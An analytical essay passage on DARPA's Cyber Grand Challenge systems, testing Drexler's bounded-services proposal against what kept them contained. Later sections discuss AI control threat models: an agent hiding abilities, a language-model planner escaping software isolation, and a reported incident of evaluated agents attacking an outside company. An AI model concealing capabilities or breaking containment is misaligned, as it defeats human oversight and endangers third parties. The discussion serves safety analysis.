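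On the public evidence, Mayhem most likely used a few rules of thumb that its builders had chosen with the score in mind, along with some real comparison of patches during the game. That would make it more flexible than Mechanical Phish, but not a system that predicted its opponents' responses and planned around them.

Shellphish released all of Mechanical Phish as open source, so anyone could check the conclusion about it. They could run it in a simulated contest, change the downtime penalty, and see whether it submitted the same patches in the same rounds. ForAllSecure would have to run this experiment on Mayhem or release the code.

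## What kept the systems within bounds, and would a stronger strategist stay within them?

The organisers and teams describe decoys, back doors and endless loops, but none of them reports a system that tried to act outside the game. The systems may have stayed inside it because of how people built them, or because DARPA gave them no way to act outside it. Which explanation is right affects how far the contest supports the well-known proposal that AI systems with narrow tasks can do the work people expect from a general-purpose agent.

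### Drexler's services

The proposal comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Writers on advanced AI had often imagined a single machine that could do any task, pursued goals in the world and improved itself. Drexler argued that developers could provide the same abilities through a collection of *services*, including the development of new services. He still allowed for agents, as one kind of product among many.

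A service is work that a system does for a person or another system. The term describes what the system does and leaves open how it works inside. Translation and internet search are services, and so is the planning that one part of a self-driving car does for the rest. Developers can build complex services from simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others.

A *bounded task* asks for a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time. A translation system may need to know a lot of history and chemistry, but its task ends when it returns the translation, so it gains nothing by planning beyond the text in front of it. An agent with a goal that extends into the indefinite future, however, has a reason to stay switched on, gain resources and become more capable, because all three would help with almost any such goal.

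Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task makes it safer, because the process removes abilities that the task does not need. He compares such a system to a race car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers. This works only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and if the system loses points for using resources and for side effects.

Mechanical Phish's patching rule fits this description well. It took in a few facts about one service and returned a decision to patch, wait or withdraw. The contest's scoring penalized only the resources that the patched programs used, so a system lost no points by using all of its own computers all day.

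### What he says about security and competition

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand some decisions to machines, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, where a human is too slow. He calls these decisions tactical. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer a person several excellent options. People can also approve a fast response in advance, as the US has done in its plans for nuclear war.

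The Cyber Grand Challenge split the decisions roughly this way. Shellphish chose a policy of always patching, and Mechanical Phish carried it out within minutes of each service's release. But Drexler expects people to revise a strategy as circumstances change, and DARPA's ban on human help prevented that. A person watching the game could have seen after two or three hours that Mechanical Phish was exploiting far fewer than 70% of the services, and could have reconsidered the policy.

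Drexler proposes a long period of security preparation before anyone builds a dangerous agent. AI services would simulate contests between attackers and defenders. The assumptions about what is possible would favour the attackers, but the defenders would have far more resources. People would then deploy the defences that held up, give them plenty of computing power, and watch for new threats. He is mainly concerned with physical security, but he mentions that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security.

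A defence of this kind relies on preparation and superior resources, so it has less need to outwit an attacker in the moment. DARPA gave all seven systems the same programs to defend and gave none of them such an advantage. The contest is more like one of Drexler's simulated exercises than the defence he hopes to build from them.

### Where the bounds lay

The table lists five limits on the systems and separates those that DARPA enforced from outside from those that existed in the systems themselves.

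| Bound | In the arena | In the systems |
|---|---|---|
| A few permitted actions | A system could submit patches, filters and exploits, and the organisers installed or launched them | Mechanical Phish's decision layer could choose only from patches and exploits it had already made |
| An isolated network | DARPA's staff removed the cables | None that the builders describe |
| One day of play | The game stopped after 96 rounds | Mechanical Phish's patching rule never planned more than a round ahead |
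| A score defined by others | DARPA wrote the formula and measured the results | People turned the formula into rules before the game |
| No learning carried into another game | The final was a single game | Mechanical Phish's patching rule learned nothing, even during the game |

The main constraint on the systems was the arena, partly because Price and colleagues did not want to dictate how teams found and fixed flaws. The organisers therefore controlled each system's output and left its internal workings to the teams.

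The limit on actions was looser than it looks. Exploits and patches are both programs, so each submission could contain behaviour that the organisers had not asked for. This is how the endless loops and back doors got in. The damage stayed small partly because the services ran on a special operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request from a program, so a hijacked service could not open files or contact other computers.

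Brumley describes the air gap as protection against outside help or interference. It was meant to stop people from cheating, but it would also have stopped a system from reaching anything beyond the contest, so no one needed to find out whether any of the systems would have tried.

A strategy could help a system only until the game ended. A system gained nothing by looking weak today to surprise a rival next week, or by saving an exploit for a later contest. A decision to withhold a patch concerned at most the next hour or two.

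The systems were also limited by their own abilities. Brumley writes that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw people have programmed it to find, while human hackers invent new kinds. His example is the timing attack, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long a program takes to respond. A system without a method for such attacks could not have used one, even if the rules allowed it.

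### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem's one test in a different contest came the day after the final, when it played capture the flag against 14 human teams at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas. In the official scores from LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the lowest-scoring human team. The winner, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), scored 113,555.

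Mayhem finished last, but Brumley says it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days, and LegitBS reports that it overtook human teams many times.

The organisers did much of the adaptation. They based their game on the Cyber Grand Challenge so that a machine could take part, and the human teams had to learn the challenge's unusual operating system. They also relaxed the rules to let people work on Mayhem's team.

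The two games did not match exactly. A PPP member who had also worked on Mayhem told Vamosi that DARPA's organisers were afraid of exposing their own software. The DEF CON organisers therefore had to write a separate version that was supposed to communicate with the systems in the same way, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem.

The new version swapped the sender and the receiver in its records of network traffic. If PPP attacked Mayhem, the record showed Mayhem attacking PPP. The human players noticed and reversed the labels, but Mayhem never detected the error. Rebert spent a night during the contest changing Mayhem to read the traffic correctly, and it then found a few more crashes. "We didn't design Mayhem to look for errors in the specification," he told Vamosi.

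This is the only change to Mayhem that Vamosi's interviewees describe in any detail. None of them mentions a change to how it decided whether to patch, although the new game probably required one. If each rival had a 2% chance of exploiting a service in a given round, the chance that at least one would succeed was 11% with six rivals and 25% with 14. If the DEF CON game penalized patching as DARPA's did, a perfect patch with ten rounds left would be worth installing against 14 rivals but not against six. Skilled human opponents would raise the risk further. A rule that estimated the risk from signs in the game might have coped with this, but one tuned to six machines might not.

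Mayhem's technical skills carried over better. One flaw let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, which PPP's players thought would be very hard to exploit. Mayhem used it against them while they were still working on it. Its exploit changed the last byte of a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong variables and opened a second way to attack it. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches, so Mayhem did patch at least some services in this game.

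Mayhem's result at DEF CON is a poor test of strategy. The services were fewer and much harder than DARPA's, Mayhem misread its traffic for part of the game, and one of its builders said he never got a clear picture of how it would have done on equal terms. The result does show that the adaptation came from people, who had to notice when something in the arena changed and rewrite the system overnight.

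Shellphish instead used Mechanical Phish as a tool for its human players, as Shoshitaishvili and colleagues discuss. The team came tenth. This arrangement is close to Drexler's idea of a service, but as Rebert pointed out, it is hard to tell whether a mixed team owes its result to the people or to the machine.

### Does the case support bounded services for defence?

A supporter of Drexler could use the contest to argue as follows:

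1. Defending software breaks down into bounded tasks, such as finding flaws, making patches, testing them and deciding when to install them.
2. Systems built from such parts competed well without a general-purpose agent in charge.
3. These systems stayed within the limits people had set.
4. People can set similar limits for defence outside a contest.
5. Competition will not force defenders to loosen those limits.

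If all five are true, defenders do not need a general agent.

The contest is good evidence that the work can be divided. Mayhem and Mechanical Phish both had separate parts for finding flaws and making patches, and at least in Mechanical Phish, a short rule was enough to connect them. But the tasks affected each other. When one patch seemed to slow the whole server, Mechanical Phish withdrew good patches in response. Drexler would add a service to coordinate the others, which is reasonable, but that service would have to see and control more than any of the parts it manages.

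It is less clear that the systems competed well. They played only against each other, and a team that did nothing would have come third. The contest included no general agent for comparison. The closest substitute is the human teams at DEF CON, all 14 of which finished ahead of Mayhem, but Mayhem's technical problems make the comparison unfair.

No system is reported to have exceeded its limits, but this is weak evidence about the systems themselves, because DARPA's arena would have produced the same record whether or not a system would have gone further if it could. For Mechanical Phish, the better evidence is its design, which anyone can check because Shellphish published the code. Its patching rule can propose only a patch, a delay or a return to the original.

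#### Defence without a fixed score

Outside a contest, defenders aren't given a scoring formula. DARPA decided that a round of downtime on a secure service would lose as many points as two rounds of successful attack. With ten rounds left, the break-even exploit rate for a perfect patch is then 20%. If a round of successful attack were instead ten times as bad as a round of downtime, the break-even rate would be 1%. A hospital protecting patient records and a company running an online game would reasonably choose different ratios, and neither would know the right ratio exactly.

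An organisation could still choose a ratio and give it to a bounded service. Drexler also points out that a system can do a task well without a formal definition of it, as translation systems do. But readers notice a bad translation quickly, whereas a defender that wrongly leaves a flaw open may not find out for months. Until then, its record looks as good as that of a defender that was right. People would find it hard to correct the service from experience, so the choice of ratio would matter a great deal.

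#### Pressure from opponents

Real attackers are also not bound by the limits of a defender's task. They can break into one machine to reach another, wait for weeks, or attack the company that supplies the defender's software. A service that only patches one program cannot track any of this, so the defender has good reasons to let it monitor more machines, retain more information, and eventually act against the attacker's own computers. Each step may be sensible, but together they turn a bounded service into something much closer to a general agent.

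Drexler would reply that people can keep making the strategic decisions and still respond quickly. That would have been practical in the contest, where Mechanical Phish patched 78 services in a little over nine hours, or one every seven minutes, so one person could have approved every patch. Human approval would be harder at a larger scale. In a separate study that Brumley describes, Mayhem checked all 37,391 programs then available for Debian, a free operating system, and found 13,875 new bugs. At seven minutes each, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 40 weeks to review them.

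People would therefore have to approve general policies, as Shellphish did, instead of single patches. This keeps them in control only if they can see how a policy is working and change it. The pressure to widen a service's powers would also remain. Drexler recognises a similar problem, and one of his questions for further research is how evolutionary pressures could produce harmful strategic behaviour in systems that were not meant to be agents.

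His safeguard is that people could use other AI systems of similar ability to check a dangerous one. He does not rely on isolation, because he expects the combined ability of the world's AI systems to far exceed that of any single one, so confining one system would leave most of that ability outside. DARPA's seven finalists competed with each other, but none of them had the job of watching for misconduct, which the organisers did, mostly afterwards.

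### Three stronger strategists

The 2016 systems used simple strategies. Improving those strategies would loosen some of the bounds but not others, depending on the improvement.

#### Solving the patching game during play

The smallest change would be to replace the fixed rule with a calculation. The system would estimate the chance of an attack and the value of its own exploits, then use something like the model by Bao and colleagues to choose the best action each round.

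This loosens only one bound, that people wrote the policy beforehand. The system could make a choice its builders had not considered, but only from a short list of actions such as attacking, patching and waiting. It would still be scored from outside and stop at a fixed last round. By Drexler's definition this is a bounded task, even if the system does it much better than any human.

Unlike the contest, real defence has no last round, so somebody would have to choose how far ahead the system looks. With 1,000 rounds left, the break-even rate for a perfect patch falls from 20% to 0.2%, so withholding one would almost never be worthwhile. But a longer view would also make some plans worthwhile that had no value in a one-day game, such as hiding an ability so that opponents underestimate it. A builder can prevent this by leaving such actions out of the model.

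#### Learning a model of opponents

A system could also learn how dangerous its rivals are. If Mechanical Phish had started with Shellphish's estimate that rivals would exploit 70% of services, and had given it as much weight as evidence from ten services, its estimate would have fallen to 40% after seeing five of 20 services exploited. At that level, patching only after an attack is the better policy, provided the system can recognise attacks.

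This would loosen the bound on learning. The estimate would be most useful if the system kept it for the next game, and that would give the system a reason to act now for the sake of later games. For example, it might launch an attack mainly to see how a rival responds, even if the attack earned nothing that day.

Opponents could also take advantage of it. ForAllSecure had Mayhem send crashing inputs in the hope that rivals would waste points on patches. A rival that learned from experience might recognize the trick after a few rounds, or it might mistakenly become more cautious for the rest of the game.

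Drexler's separation between learning and acting would restore most of this bound. Developers could wipe the system's memory after each game, keep the records, and train and test a new version before the next game. Rebert's overnight repair was a crude form of the same process. But a defender that learns only between versions will respond slowly to an opponent that changes its methods every hour.

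#### A language-model planner with general tools

The largest change would be to put a large language model in charge. Such a model is trained on a huge amount of text and can write plans and code. With general tools, it could run any command, including programs it wrote itself, and use the network. Its builders would describe the goal in words, such as "protect these services and win".

This could loosen all five bounds:

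- The planner could take any action its tools allow, instead of choosing from a list.
- It would probably need a network connection, both to use its tools and to reach the computers that run the model.
- A planner that keeps notes could continue a plan from one day to the next.
- The model would have to interpret its instructions, so it could misunderstand what counts as winning or find a way of winning that nobody wanted.
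- It would arrive with knowledge from its training, perhaps including published accounts of earlier contests.

Drexler would not worry much about the knowledge, since he thinks a system can know a great deal and still do only a narrow task. The loss of focus is a more serious problem for his argument. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, because developers would remove abilities the task did not need. A general language model can translate and plan routes. Developers find it useful to build one model with many abilities and use it for everything, so they have not done the optimisation that was supposed to keep services narrow.

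Almost all the remaining limits would then come from the arena. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation the month before had attacked an outside company. DARPA physically disconnected its machines from outside networks, but most isolation depends on software, and a system good at finding software flaws may find one in the software that contains it.

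A builder could still use a language model without giving it general tools. All the systems in DARPA's 2025 contest used language models, but they could score only by submitting a few kinds of answer, which the organisers checked. A defensive service could go further and accept only patches, because a defender can test an exploit on its own copy of a program without sending it to anyone. The organisers would still have to examine the patches closely, since a patch can contain a back door.
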